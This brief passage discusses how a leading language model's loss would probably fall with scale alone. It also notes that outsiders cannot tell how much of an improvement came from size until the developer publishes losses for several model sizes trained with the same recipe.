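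Judging by public model families, a leading model's loss would very probably fall if its developer made it larger and changed nothing else. The improvement would probably be spread across positions and words much as it is in those families. Nobody outside the company can check how much of an actual improvement came from size until the company publishes losses for several model sizes trained with the same recipe.
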